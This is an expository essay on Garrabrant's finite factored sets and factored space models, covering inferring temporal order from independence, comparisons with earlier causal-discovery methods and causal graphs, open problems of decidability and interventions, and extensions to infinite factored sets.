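|---|---|---|---|
| **first bit 0** | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| **first bit 1** | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| **total** | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1 |

The bits are dependent, since independence would require 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.176 in the first cell. In a causal graph, this dependence could come from an arrow from the first bit to the second, an arrow from the second to the first, or a hidden common cause. Conditional independence can't distinguish these explanations, because there is no third variable to condition on.

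But whether the bits agree also partitions the four outcomes. The first bit is 0 with probability 0.40, and the bits agree with probability 0.80. Both happen with probability 0.32, which is 0.40 × 0.80. The other three combinations also match, so the first bit is independent of agreement. The second bit isn't. It is 0 with probability 0.44, so independence would require the bits to both be 0 with probability 0.44 × 0.80 = 0.352, but the table has 0.32.

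Let X be the first bit, Y the second, and V whether the two agree. X comes before Y in any model where X is orthogonal to V and V is not orthogonal to itself. The second condition means only that V can vary.

1. Y and V together determine X, so H_X is contained in the union of H_Y and H_V. It has no factor in common with H_V, so it is contained in H_Y. (The proof in the paper has an intersection sign here where it needs a union.)
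2. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning H_V is contained in H_Y.
3. Since V can vary, H_V contains at least one factor. This factor is in H_Y but not in H_X, so X is strictly before Y.

The simplest model that fits has X and V as its factors. It describes a message bit sent over a line that flips 20% of bits. In another model, the bit is sent over two lines in a row, each of which flips about 11.3% of bits. This model has three factors and eight elements, and V depends on both lines, but X is still strictly before Y.

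A model with the opposite order can produce the same table. In this model, the second bit comes first and is 0 with probability 0.44, and the first bit is a copy of it with 3/11 of the zeros and 1/7 of the ones flipped. The factors are the second bit, what happens to a 0 and what happens to a 1. X and V both depend on all three, so they aren't orthogonal, and the model breaks the first rule. If the line flipped 28% of zeros instead of 3/11 (about 27%), X and V would no longer be independent. The inference excludes this model because it needs finely tuned error rates to match the data.

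With four outcomes that all have positive probability, we can work out every case. Two nontrivial variables can be independent only if every combination of their values is possible, so each must divide the outcomes into two pairs. Only X, Y and V do this. Conditioning on a nontrivial variable adds no informative tests, because each of its parts has at most three outcomes. The result therefore depends only on which of three pairs are independent:

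| independent pairs | what follows |
|---|---|
| **none** | no order among X, Y and V |
| **X and V only** | X and V are before Y |
| **Y and V only** | Y and V are before X |
| **X and Y only** | X and Y are before V |
| **two or three pairs** | no model fits |

### Three bits

Garrabrant's second example adds a third bit, Z, and uses conditional orthogonality. The database has six rules:

- X is orthogonal to V.
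- X is orthogonal to Z given Y.
- V is orthogonal to Z given Y.
- X is not orthogonal to Z.
- V is not orthogonal to Z.
- Z is not orthogonal to itself given Y, so Y doesn't determine Z.

From these it follows that X is before Y and Y is before Z.

As a numerical example, suppose the first two bits are as before, and the third bit is the result of sending the second over another line, which flips 10% of zeros and 30% of ones. The third bit is then 0 in 78% of cases where the first bit is 0 and in 42% where it is 1. It is 0 in 54% of cases where the first two bits agree and in 66% where they differ. Given the second bit, the third is independent of both the first bit and whether the first two agree.

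A graph search that considers only the three bits would find that X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y. Two chains and a fork all fit this pattern, so the search can't determine the direction of the arrows. The two-bit argument can't determine the order of Y and Z on its own either. The second line flips ones more often than zeros, so whether Y and Z agree isn't independent of either bit. The six rules determine the whole order because they include V.

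The proof first repeats the two-bit argument to show that H_Y contains both H_X and H_V. Since X and V determine Y, H_Y is the union of H_X and H_V.

Once we know Y, X and V determine each other, so a factor that affects X can no longer vary independently of the factors that affect V. All the factors in H_Y therefore form one block, and X's conditional history is the whole block. Since X is orthogonal to Z given Y, Z's conditional history contains none of these factors, so Z depends only on factors outside H_Y when Y is fixed.

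X and Z are not orthogonal, so some factor in H_X can change Z. When it does, it must also change Y, since otherwise Z wouldn't change. If we fix the factors outside H_Y at the values they have in that case, Z is different for the two values of Y. Every factor in H_Y can change Y for some setting of the other factors in H_Y, and doing so also changes Z, so H_Z contains H_Y. Y doesn't determine Z, so Z also depends on at least one factor outside H_Y, and Y is therefore strictly before Z.

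Garrabrant also has to show that the rules are consistent, since inconsistent rules would imply any conclusion. He does this with a twelve-element model whose factors are X, V and a third factor with three values, which sets the last bit to 0, sets it to 1 or copies the second bit. If these happen with probabilities 30%, 10% and 60%, the model produces exactly the second line described above. A commenter on the *Finite Factored Sets* posts suggested an eight-element model whose third factor is whether the last two bits agree. This model also obeys the six rules, but it can't produce the second line because it flips zeros and ones equally often.

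### Earlier methods for two variables

In his talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant says that starting from a given list of variables has kept people from asking whether X is independent of "X XOR Y", which carries the same information as V. But researchers in causal inference had asked it before.

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, suppose that an effect is a function of its cause plus noise that is independent of the cause:

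$$Y = f(X) + N, \qquad N \text{ independent of } X$$

For variables whose values form a cycle, such as days of the week, Peters and colleagues use addition that wraps around. With two values, this addition is XOR. If f leaves X unchanged, the noise N is 0 exactly when the bits agree, so checking that N is independent of X is the same as the two-bit test. They try to fit the model in both directions, and if it fits in only one, they take that to be the direction of causation. For the table above, it fits from the first bit to the second but not in reverse.

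Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, also study two binary variables. They allow any number of hidden causes and don't require the noise to be additive. For each way in which the variables could depend on one another and on hidden causes, they eliminate the unknown probabilities of the hidden causes. This leaves equations and inequalities that the observed probabilities must satisfy. If the first bit causes the second and independent noise sometimes flips it, the equation is

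$$P(00)\,P(10) = P(01)\,P(11).$$

Both sides are 0.0384 for the table above. The equation for the opposite direction, P(00)P(01) = P(10)P(11), fails because the left side is 0.0256 and the right side is 0.0576. Lee and Spekkens catalogue the possible classes for up to four binary hidden causes. They have evidence, but no proof, that further hidden causes add no new classes.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that infers causes from independence between functions of variables, and describe it as limited to two binary variables. This is true of Lee and Spekkens's work, but Peters and colleagues allow the two variables to have many values.

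The test is therefore old, but Garrabrant's justification for it is new. Peters and colleagues adopt the principle that if a model fits in only one direction, that direction reveals the cause. Garrabrant instead assumes that independence reflects orthogonality, and proves that the order then holds in every model, including those with hidden factors. The proof needs only that X is orthogonal to V, that V can vary, and that any two of X, Y and V determine the third. These conditions don't involve addition, so the proof also covers variables with more than two values and any noise whose effect could be undone if the noise were known. The three-bit example goes further by combining this argument with conditional independence.

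Garrabrant's approach can give a weaker conclusion than the older one when f merges several values of X. The same proof then shows only that f(X) comes before Y, not that X does, because X may contain details that never affect Y. Peters and colleagues also have a working algorithm, which they tested on synthetic and real data, whereas Garrabrant's paper doesn't provide one.

### When independence is accidental

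Suppose that the first bit is fair and the line still flips 20% of bits:

| | second bit 0 | second bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **first bit 0** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **first bit 1** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The second bit is now fair too, and agreement is independent of each bit. If we treat both independences as orthogonality, composition makes V orthogonal to itself. Only a constant can be orthogonal to itself, and V can vary. The same contradiction arises with four equally likely strings. So no model fits, even though we have just described the process that produced the data.

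The definition of an inferred order works badly in this case. A claim about every model is true if there are no models, so the definition implies both that X comes before Y and that Y comes before X. The mistake is easier to miss if someone uses only some of the independences, because the one between X and V leads to "X before Y" and the one between Y and V leads to "Y before X".

In the geometry used by Lee and Spekkens, the distributions on four outcomes form a solid tetrahedron with one outcome at each corner. Each of the three possible independences between X, Y and V defines a curved surface inside it. The inference gives an order for distributions that lie on exactly one surface. Any two of the surfaces meet in a line, where no model fits. The fair-bit distributions make up one of these lines, and all three lines cross at the uniform distribution, in which the four outcomes are equally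 likely.

Peters and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity. They prove that their model can fit in both directions when the cause is uniformly distributed, and their method then leaves the direction undecided. This seems the better response, since the data are compatible with either order. A method based on databases could do the same by checking for consistency before reporting any order.

Fair bits can result from how variables are defined, not just from rare coincidences. A reader of Garrabrant's talk gave the example of recording whether people are above the median height and whether they are above the median age. By the definition of a median, each answer is "yes" for half of the people. Whether the two answers agree is then independent of each answer, however height and age are related. Splitting any two variables at their medians therefore creates the same problem.

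The dependence between the second bit and agreement is hard to detect when the first bit is nearly fair. In the original table, their correlation has a magnitude of about 0.16, and distinguishing it from zero at two standard errors takes about 150 observations. If the first bit is 0 with probability 0.51 and the error rate stays at 20%, the correlation falls to 0.016 and more than 15,000 observations are needed. With fewer observations, someone could easily mistake this dependence for independence and conclude that no model fits.

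The inference assumes a counterpart of faithfulness in causal graphs, the condition that all independences come from the structure of the graph. *Time series causal discovery with variable lags* (2026) lists faithfulness among the assumptions that are often too restrictive for real data. Garrabrant's version is stricter because it covers every variable one can define on the outcomes. The fair-bit table is faithful to a graph with one arrow from the first bit to the second, since the graph implies no independence between the bits and the table has none. The problem appears only when we add agreement as a variable. Four outcomes have 15 partitions and eight have 4,140, so there are many more opportunities for accidental independence.

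Garrabrant replied that the inference is meant for probabilities in "general position", meaning those without special coincidences for a given structure. This answers such objections for arbitrary biases, but not for medians or fair coins.

For these cases, he suggested extending the theory to factored sets with symmetries. One symmetry could swap the values of a factor, as with the sides of a fair coin, and another could swap whole factors, as with repeated tosses of one coin. Some independences would then come from symmetry instead of orthogonality, and he accepted that this would make orthogonality harder to infer from observed independences.

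He also proposes letting f be undefined for some elements of S, so that a model can represent filtered data. This doesn't solve the problem of the fair bits, because composition also holds for conditional orthogonality. V would still be orthogonal to itself given that the outcome passed the filter, so it would have to be constant among the outcomes we see.

The inference can also miss an order that exists. Suppose one bit records whether a person has a car on Monday and the other whether they have one on Tuesday. If people without a car are more likely to get one than people with a car are to lose theirs, whether the two bits agree depends on Monday's bit, and the two-bit argument doesn't apply. Garrabrant pointed out that he claims only that if X is orthogonal to V, then X is before Y; the converse needn't hold. For two bits, the inference works only if errors are equally likely for zeros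 and ones.

### Colour, number and "grue"

Garrabrant thinks the two-bit result is also about which concepts are basic. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and its colour and number are independent. The symbol is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Someone could describe every symbol by its colour and whether it is grue, and define its number from those. Neither vocabulary is logically more basic, because any two of the three properties determine the third.

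The probabilities can break this symmetry. Let 40% of symbols be blue and 80% be zeros, with colour and number independent. Then 44% of symbols are bleen, but the share is 80% among blue symbols, 20% among green ones, 40% among zeros and 60% among ones, so grueness depends on both colour and number. These probabilities match the two-bit table, with colour as the first bit, grueness as the second, and number as whether the two bits agree. Colour and number therefore come before grueness, and Garrabrant takes this to mean that they are more primitive and grueness is derived from them.

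If half of the symbols are blue, number is independent of both colour and grueness, so we can no longer tell from the probabilities which of the two is more basic.

The words "grue" and "bleen" come from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose original puzzle is harder. He called an object grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date has been both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support both the prediction that later ones will be green and the prediction that they will be grue. Garrabrant's method requires a probability for each combination of colour and time, but observations made before the date provide none for the later combinations. The method can help us choose concepts once we have the probabilities, but it can't solve Goodman's problem of how to extend those probabilities to unobserved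 cases.

### Whether a computer could do it

The two proofs above use reasoning specific to each example. The first question for a general method is whether the problem is decidable, meaning that a computer could always determine in finite time whether a given order follows from a given database. Garrabrant left this question open in 2021.

If an order doesn't follow from the rules, a computer can eventually show this by searching through finite models of increasing size until it finds one that fits the rules and violates the order. If the order does follow, the search never ends, because a consistent database always has infinitely many models, since one can keep adding factors that f ignores. A limit on the size of the models to check, depending only on the number of outcomes, would solve this, but Garrabrant didn't have one. A computer could also search for proofs like the two above, but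 it isn't clear that every valid order has such a proof.

Even a decidable problem can take too long to solve in practice. A complete database for three bits has to classify every triple of the 4,140 partitions, which is about 71 billion triples. For four bits, there are more than ten billion partitions. A useful algorithm would have to find the few relevant rules a proof needs without knowing the answer in advance.

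It may also be possible to infer an order without any independence. Suppose three coins of unknown bias determine which of five outcomes occurs. A distribution on five outcomes has four free probabilities, but the coins have only three biases, so they can't produce every distribution. The probabilities they do produce have to satisfy some equation, which could reveal something about the factors even if no two nontrivial variables are independent. Lee and Spekkens derive equations of this kind for two binary variables. Garrabrant raises the possibility for factored sets in general but doesn't develop a method.

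Later work has mostly consisted of examples and partial steps. The forum posts tagged *Finite Factored Sets* include Thomas Kehrenberg's toy examples from March 2022 and two posts by J Bostock from early 2024 on relating factored sets to Bayes nets, which are graphs with probabilities attached. In January 2023, David Reber asked on the forum LessWrong whether factored sets could help with causal representation learning, which tries to find both the variables and the causal relations between them. His examples were learning about objects from video and finding the concepts inside a large language model. Someone working on the theory replied that they were writing up a proof of decidability and would probably work on efficiency next. The list of tagged posts doesn't include such a proof.

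Nobody has supplied the right variables in Reber's examples, so they suit the theory's aims well. But they are far beyond the methods described here. A black-and-white image of only 4 × 4 pixels has 65,536 possible outcomes. One would have to estimate a probability for each outcome, then search a vast number of partitions for informative independences, and most of those partitions don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as an object.

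## Variables that determine one another: factored space models and causal graphs

An object's position in an image is a function of the pixels, just as the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles. A model that contains both the details and a summary of them therefore has variables that determine one another, and causal graphs handle such variables badly. *Factored Space Models*, a 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives this as its main argument for factored sets. For the paper, Mayer restated the theory in terms of random variables, and Magdalena Wache worked out how it relates to causal graphs and wrote most of the text.

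### A mean and its measurements

The paper's main example consists of some measurements, their mean, and a third variable that depends on the mean. Suppose thermometers in two rooms each read 20 or 22 degrees, independently. Let X be the pair of readings and Y their mean, which is 20, 21 or 22. Let Z be the number on a display that shows the mean but sometimes adds a degree by mistake.

If we know the mean, the separate readings give no more information about the display, so X and Z are independent given Y. The readings determine the mean, so Y and Z are independent given X. But Z isn't independent of X and Y together, because the display reflects the temperature.

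No causal graph can represent all three facts, because d-separation always obeys the *intersection axiom*. In this case, the axiom requires that

$$Z \perp X \mid Y \quad\text{and}\quad Z \perp Y \mid X \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Z \perp (X, Y).$$

To see why d-separation obeys it, suppose some path connects Z to X or Y and is open when we know nothing. No arrows collide on such a path. Starting from Z, the path reaches a first node that belongs to X or Y. If that node belongs to X, the path up to it contains no node of Y, so knowing Y doesn't block that stretch, and Z and X aren't d-separated given Y. If the node belongs to Y, then Z and Y aren't d-separated given X, for the same reason. So if both d-separations hold, there is no such path. The argument still works if the graph contains hidden variables, so adding them wouldn't help.

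The natural graph is X → Y → Z. It implies that the readings give no more information about Z once we know the mean, but it doesn't capture the independence of Y and Z given X, because conditioning on X doesn't block the arrow from Y to Z. The graph therefore satisfies the Markov condition but not faithfulness.

Probabilities don't have to obey the intersection axiom. As Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, explain, it holds if every combination of values has positive probability. When one variable determines another, some combinations are impossible, such as two readings of 20 with a mean of 22. Structural independence, the paper's name for orthogonality, can also violate the axiom:

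| | intersection | composition |
|---|---|---|
| **independence in a distribution** | can fail | can fail |
| **d-separation** | always holds | always holds |
| **structural independence** | can fail | always holds |

### An older rule for determined variables

Researchers in causal inference noticed this problem in the 1980s. Pearl and colleagues describe an extended rule called *D-separation*, with a capital D. The modeller marks the nodes that are functions of their parents. A path is then also blocked if the known variables determine the value of any node on it.

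By Pearl's definition, D-separation covers the example of the mean, although Garrabrant and colleagues say it doesn't. The readings determine the mean, and the mean is a node on the path from itself to the display, so knowing the readings blocks that path. Mooij (2026) confirms in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* that a determined node at the end of a path is enough to block it. Mooij also proves that D-separation is the same as ordinary d-separation once the known set includes every variable that the known variables determine. In the example, this means adding the mean to the readings.

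D-separation misses other cases because it lets parents determine a child but not the reverse. Suppose somebody writes down the first room's reading and occasionally gets it wrong. If we know the mean and the second reading, we can calculate the first, so the note adds no information about it. D-separation doesn't detect this, because the first reading is a parent of the mean. *Error AMP Chain Graphs* (2013) uses a broader rule for some other kinds of graph, under which any function of the known variables counts as determined. A similar rule would cover this case.

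The two envelopes from earlier are harder for a causal graph to handle than the mean, so they are a stronger argument for factored sets. A coin toss decides which of two dice sets Ann's amount and which sets Bob's. A causal graph needs arrows from both dice to both amounts, so each die connects the amounts by a path. Knowing the coin doesn't determine either die, so even the broader rule leaves these paths open. Yet the amounts are independent given the coin. Factored sets capture this independence by using a separate history for each result of the toss.

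A second advantage of a factored set is that it already includes every function of its factors. D-separation applies only to variables drawn as nodes, so to ask about the difference between the two readings, we have to add it to the graph and mark it as determined.

### The definition

A *factored space* is a finite set that is a Cartesian product of other sets, which are its factors. A *factored space model* adds a function O that gives the observation resulting from each element:

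$$S = S_1 \times S_2 \times \dots \times S_n, \qquad O : S \to \mathrm{Obs}$$

It is a model of a probability distribution P on the observations if we can choose a distribution for each factor, independently of the others, so that O produces P. (The paper writes Ω for the product, but S matches the notation used so far.)

Most of the vocabulary corresponds directly to that of factored sets:

| finite factored sets | factored space models |
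|---|---|
| a set with a factorization | a product of sets |
| factor | background variable |
| partition | random variable |
| X is finer than Y | Y is derived from X |
| learning E doesn't entangle the factors in C with the rest | C disintegrates E |
| history | history |
| orthogonality | structural independence |
| before | structural time |

The main change is that a factored space is defined as a product from the start. This makes it simpler to work with but obscures the question of where the factors come from.

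The two kinds of model also relate to data differently. A factored space model only has to be able to produce the right probabilities, and doesn't have to satisfy a database of rules about orthogonality. Even a model with a single factor can produce the right probabilities, so we need a further condition to pick out the informative models.

For the thermometers, we can use three factors: the first reading, the second reading and the display's error. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 elements. The histories are:

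| | knowing nothing | given the readings | given a mean of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **readings (X)** | both readings | nothing | both readings |
| **mean (Y)** | both readings | nothing | nothing |
| **display (Z)** | both readings, error | error | error |

If the mean is 21, one room reads 20 and the other 22, so the two readings depend on each other but not on the error. If the mean is 20 or 22, it determines both readings, and their history is empty. The readings and the display therefore have disjoint histories given any value of the mean, and the mean and the display have disjoint histories given the readings. If we know neither the mean nor the readings, the histories overlap. The model represents all three facts, which no graph could represent together.

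### From a causal graph to a factored space

Garrabrant and colleagues turn any causal graph whose variables have finitely many values into a factored space model by creating one factor for each node and each combination of values its parents could have. Each factor specifies the value its node takes if the parents have those values. We can then find the value of every node by starting with the nodes that have no parents and working forwards, using the factor at each node that matches its parents' values.

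Take the graph X → Y with two binary variables. X has no parents, so it gets one factor. Y gets two, one for each value of X. The model has three factors and eight elements:

| X | Y if X is 0 | Y if X is 1 | observed X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Each observation comes from two elements, which differ only in the factor that didn't apply. Suppose X is the message bit from the previous section, which is 0 with probability 0.4, and Y is the bit received over a line that flips 20% of bits. The probability of observing 00 is then 0.4 × 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.32, as before.

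The construction preserves three things:

- A distribution splits into one term per node, as the graph requires, exactly when the factored space model is a model of it.
- Two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third exactly when they are structurally independent given it.
- One node is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly before it.

The first result holds because the probabilities for the factors are the same numbers used in the graph. In Pearl's example of the wet pavement, the season gets one factor, rain and the sprinkler get four each, wetness gets four and slipperiness gets two. These 15 factors have 17 free probabilities in total, the same number as the graph. The paper calls the correspondence one-to-one, but this is strictly true only if every combination of parent values has positive probability. Otherwise some factor never applies, and its distribution makes no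 difference. This exception doesn't affect the three results.

The second follows from the first because the graph and the model then allow the same distributions of observations, and d-separation and structural independence each hold exactly when the variables are independent in every allowed distribution. The third holds because a node's history consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors.

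The drawback is that the factored space is large. The five variables of the pavement example have 64 possible combinations of values, but the factored space has 4 × 2¹⁴ = 65,536 elements, because each element also specifies what would have happened in every season and after every combination of rain and sprinkler.

### Perfect maps

A graph is a *perfect map* of a distribution if d-separation in the graph agrees exactly with independence in the distribution, so that both the Markov condition and faithfulness hold. A factored space model is a perfect map for a chosen list of variables if structural independence among those variables agrees exactly with their independence in the distribution. The results above imply that if a graph is a perfect map, so is the factored space model built from it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some distributions have a factored space model as a perfect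 map but no graph as one, so factored space models are more expressive than graphs.

The proof uses a number that can be 0, 1 or 2 and a second variable that records whether the number is above 0. The number determines the second variable, so the second variable is independent of itself given the number. No graph can represent this, since a node is never d-separated from itself unless we know its value. But Pearl and colleagues define perfect maps only for sets of variables that don't overlap, and under that definition a graph with a single arrow between the two variables is a perfect map. The thermometers are a better counterexample. The model with three factors is a perfect map for X, Y and Z as long as every element has positive probability, and no graph is a perfect map for them even under the narrower definition.

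Some distributions have no perfect map of either kind, such as the earlier case of two fair, independent bits and whether they agree.

Whether a model is a perfect map also depends on which variables we list. The eight-element model of the noisy line is a perfect map for the sent and received bits. It is no longer one if we add a third variable, whether the two bits agree, because agreement depends on all three factors in the model but is independent of the sent bit in the data. The smaller model whose factors are the sent bit and agreement is a perfect map for all three variables. So translating a graph into a factored space doesn't by itself reveal anything new about functions of its variables.

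### One model or several

Researchers in *causal abstraction* also study how detailed descriptions relate to coarse ones, but they usually give each level its own causal model and define when one model is an abstraction of another. Beckers and Halpern compare several such definitions in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Part of their motivation is explainable AI, where the only available causal model is often too complicated for people to understand.

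Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this division into separate models may come from the limits of graphs. If one graph can't represent both a gas's temperature and the energies of its particles, it is natural to use two graphs and a translation between them. A factored space model can include both levels and represent which variables are independent across them. For example, a thermometer that responds only to the gas's temperature is independent of the particles' energies given that temperature, just as the display is independent of the readings given their mean.

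However, keeping the models separate also lets us test whether the summary is a good basis for decisions. Definitions of causal abstraction typically require that changing the detailed system and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then making the corresponding change to the coarse model. Structural independence has no such test, so it can't replace the translation between models, even if it makes the translation less necessary for questions about independence.

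Exactness is a problem for both approaches. Beckers and Halpern note that most real mappings between levels are only approximately correct, and they name approximate abstraction as a goal. In a factored space, if the display responds even slightly more to the first room than to the second, the readings and the display are no longer structurally independent given the mean. A real thermometer touches only some of the gas, so its reading depends on more than the overall temperature, and the useful independence between levels is approximate.

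### Changing a variable

Causal graphs are useful largely for predicting the effects of interventions. To work out what happens if somebody switches the sprinkler on, one deletes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler and sets the sprinkler's value to "on". *Factored Space Models* doesn't define interventions, and the noisy line shows why it isn't obvious how to define them.

In the eight-element model, we can make the received bit 1 by setting both of its factors to 1. The sent bit keeps its distribution, as it would if somebody tampered with the receiver. The smaller model, whose factors are the sent bit and agreement, has no factor that belongs to the received bit alone. For the received bit to always be 1 while the sent bit can still be 0 or 1, the line must make an error exactly when the sent bit is 0. Errors would then depend on the sent bit, but the model requires its factors to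 be independent. So the smaller model can't represent this simple intervention, even though it represents the independences best.

The two models produce the same observations but differ on what would have happened if the other bit had been sent. In the smaller one, a different bit would always have arrived. In the larger one, the values for "Y if X is 0" and "Y if X is 1" are independent, so they differ with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

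Another problem with derived variables is that there may be many ways to set them. Someone who wants a mean of 21 degrees can make either room the warmer one, and the choice matters to the people in each room. Mooij studies a similar ambiguity in a bathtub that is draining as fast as it fills. One can fix the water's depth by cutting the tub off at that height and letting it overflow. The depth then determines the pressure at the drain, and the pressure determines how much drains out. One can also seal the tub at that height with the water filling it completely. Outflow then still equals inflow, and the pressure takes whatever value that requires. The depth is the same in both cases, but the pressure and the outflow through the drain can differ.

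Mooij therefore represents a system by its equations as well as its variables, and requires an intervention to specify which equation it replaces. The framework extends d-separation to systems with feedback and gives rules for deciding which probabilities stay the same after an intervention. It supplies much of what factored space models lack, but only when the variables and equations are already given.

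*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) also uses products, but to reason about what would have happened. It takes the product of a set of actual outcomes and a set of counterfactual ones, so the components are parallel worlds rather than independent sources of randomness.

Neither of these formalisms extends factored sets, and no later work seems to have fully developed a theory of interventions for factored space models. Factored space models also lack a practical algorithm for learning a model from data. Mooij's framework lacks one too, and Mooij lists learning the structure as future work.

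### Speculation about neural networks and self-reference

Garrabrant and colleagues are interested in using their theory to interpret neural networks, as other researchers have done with causal abstraction, but they don't develop the idea. More speculatively, they suggest that it could help us understand systems that refer to themselves. A language model that reasons about its own reasoning may have no clean division into levels, because a summary of its thoughts can influence the thoughts that follow. They also hope that a theory of causality across levels will help describe agents, which are systems that are best understood in terms of their goals or that act based on their model of the consequences.

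A factored space can contain both a thought and a summary of it, since both are functions of the factors. It is less clear whether the theory can usefully describe how they influence each other. Apart from any deliberate randomness, a trained neural network computes a fixed function of its input. If the factors describe only what produced the input, many variables in both early and late layers will depend on every factor. These variables then have the same history, so none is strictly before another, even though the network computes the late ones from the early ones. The same would be true of a thought and a later thought that it influenced.

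Giving each layer its own source of noise would restore the order, but the real network has no such noise. Researchers who apply causal abstraction to neural networks avoid this problem by intervening on the layers directly, for example by replacing the activations from one input with those from another.

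## Factored sets with infinitely many elements

The theory so far covers only finite sets, but some quantities, such as temperature, can take infinitely many values, and some processes never end. A factored set can be infinite in two ways. It can have finitely many factors, at least one of which has infinitely many values. For example, a point in a square has two coordinates, each with infinitely many possible values. It can also have infinitely many factors, such as the tosses in an endless series of coin tosses. Garrabrant calls a factored set *finite-dimensional* if it has finitely many factors, however many values each factor has.

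Every variable still has a history in the finite-dimensional case, because only finitely many sets of factors generate it and we can intersect them all as before, but this argument fails with infinitely many factors.

### Finitely many ones

Let S be the set of all infinite sequences of bits, with each bit as a factor, and consider the variable that is 1 if a sequence has finitely many ones and 0 otherwise. We can ignore any finite set of bits, such as the first million, without affecting this variable. We can't ignore infinitely many bits, because the ignored bits might all be ones. So a set of factors generates this variable exactly when it leaves out only finitely many bits.

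There is no smallest set of bits that generates the variable, since we can always drop one more bit. Every bit is missing from at least one generating set, so the intersection of all of them is empty. But the empty set doesn't generate the variable, because the variable has two possible values. If we still call the intersection its history, the variable is orthogonal to itself, which in the finite theory is true only of a trivial partition.

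Garrabrant suggests that this might be an advantage, because it fits Kolmogorov's zero–one law. Under this law, if the bits are independent, any event that can't be affected by changing finitely many of them has probability 0 or 1. If the bits are fair, then with probability 1 there are infinitely many ones. If the nth bit is 1 with probability 1/2ⁿ, the expected number of ones is 1, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many. In both cases, the variable for whether there are infinitely many ones is constant with probability 1, so it is independent of itself.

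### All zeros and all ones

Garrabrant's other example may be a problem for the fundamental theorem. Under that theorem, two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Let X be whether every bit is 0, and Y whether every bit is 1. Changing any one bit of the all-zero sequence changes X, so the history of X contains every bit. The history of Y also contains every bit, so X and Y are not orthogonal.

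Now let pₙ be the probability that the nth bit is 1. If the bits are independent, then

$$P(\text{all } 0)\,P(\text{all } 1) = \prod_{n=1}^{\infty} (1-p_n)\,p_n = 0,$$

because each term is at most 1/4. At least one of the two sequences therefore has probability zero, and an event with probability zero is independent of everything. So X and Y are independent in every such distribution without being orthogonal. This can't happen with finitely many bits. If they are all fair, both sequences have positive probability but can't occur together, so X and Y are dependent.

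Garrabrant therefore doesn't expect the theorem to hold for infinitely many factors, but he conjectures that it holds for all finite-dimensional factored sets. His proof doesn't cover those with infinitely many elements, because it represents each subset by a polynomial with one term per element.

### Three candidate definitions

For infinitely many factors, Garrabrant considers three definitions:

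- *Disjoint generating sets.* X and Y are orthogonal if some set of factors generates X and another set, with no factor in common, generates Y. One then defines "before" in terms of orthogonality.
- *Intersection.* The history of a variable is the intersection of all the sets that generate it, and orthogonality still means having disjoint histories.
- *Grouping.* X and Y are orthogonal if one can merge the factors into finitely many groups, treat each group as one factor, and find that X and Y are orthogonal in the resulting finite-dimensional factored set.

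The first and third differ when we condition on a variable with infinitely many values, because the third requires a single grouping that works for every value. Garrabrant prefers the third because he conjectures that it can satisfy the five rules of conditional orthogonality and that the others can't.

The first definition fails when we add a factor N that can be any positive whole number. Let X be whether there are finitely many ones, and let W be the first N bits. X is orthogonal to N. Given N, X is also orthogonal to W, because the later bits are enough to determine X. By the contraction rule, X should then be orthogonal to N and W together. But it isn't, because N can be arbitrarily large, so N and W together depend on every bit, and X can't be generated without using any bits.

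Grouping avoids this contradiction because it doesn't count X as orthogonal to W given N. In any grouping, some group contains infinitely many bits. X always depends on that group, and so does W when N is large enough.

The intersection definition fails even for yes-or-no variables. It gives X an empty history, so X is orthogonal to everything. By the weak union rule, X should stay orthogonal to everything whatever we learn. Suppose we add one extra bit and learn that it is 1 exactly when there are finitely many ones. The extra bit and X now determine each other, and every set that generates either of them includes the extra bit, so the extra bit is in both histories and the two variables are not orthogonal.

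### Countably factored spaces

In September 2021, a forum member called Diffractor made the intersection definition work by restricting which partitions count as variables. *Countably Factored Spaces* requires S to be a *compact metrizable space*. Metrizable means that one can define distances between the elements, and compact means that every infinite sequence of elements has a subsequence that converges to an element of S. One example is the set of numbers from 0 to 1, including both endpoints. Another is the set of infinite bit sequences, if we count two sequences as close when they agree on a long initial stretch. The whole number line is not compact, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges.

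A partition of S gives a *quotient space*, in which each part becomes a single point. Diffractor allows only partitions whose quotient space is *Hausdorff*, meaning that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The quotient is then also compact and metrizable. In effect, variables have to be continuous, so if a sequence of elements converges, the variable's values do too.

This rules out both of Garrabrant's examples. The sequences 1000…, 1100…, 1110…, and so on each have finitely many ones, but they converge to the sequence of all ones. Likewise, 1000…, 0100…, 0010…, and so on each contain a one, but they converge to the sequence of all zeros.

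Continuity also ensures that histories exist. Suppose each set of factors in a shrinking sequence generates X. For any elements s and t, each set gives a combined element that matches s on the factors in the set and t on the others. This element lies in the same part of X as s, because the set generates X. Every factor either stays in all the sets or drops out at some point, so the combined elements converge to the one given by the intersection of the sets. Since X is continuous, this limit also lies in the same part as s, so the intersection generates X. Diffractor shows that a compact metrizable space can have only countably many factors, so a shrinking sequence of this kind can reach the intersection of all the generating sets.

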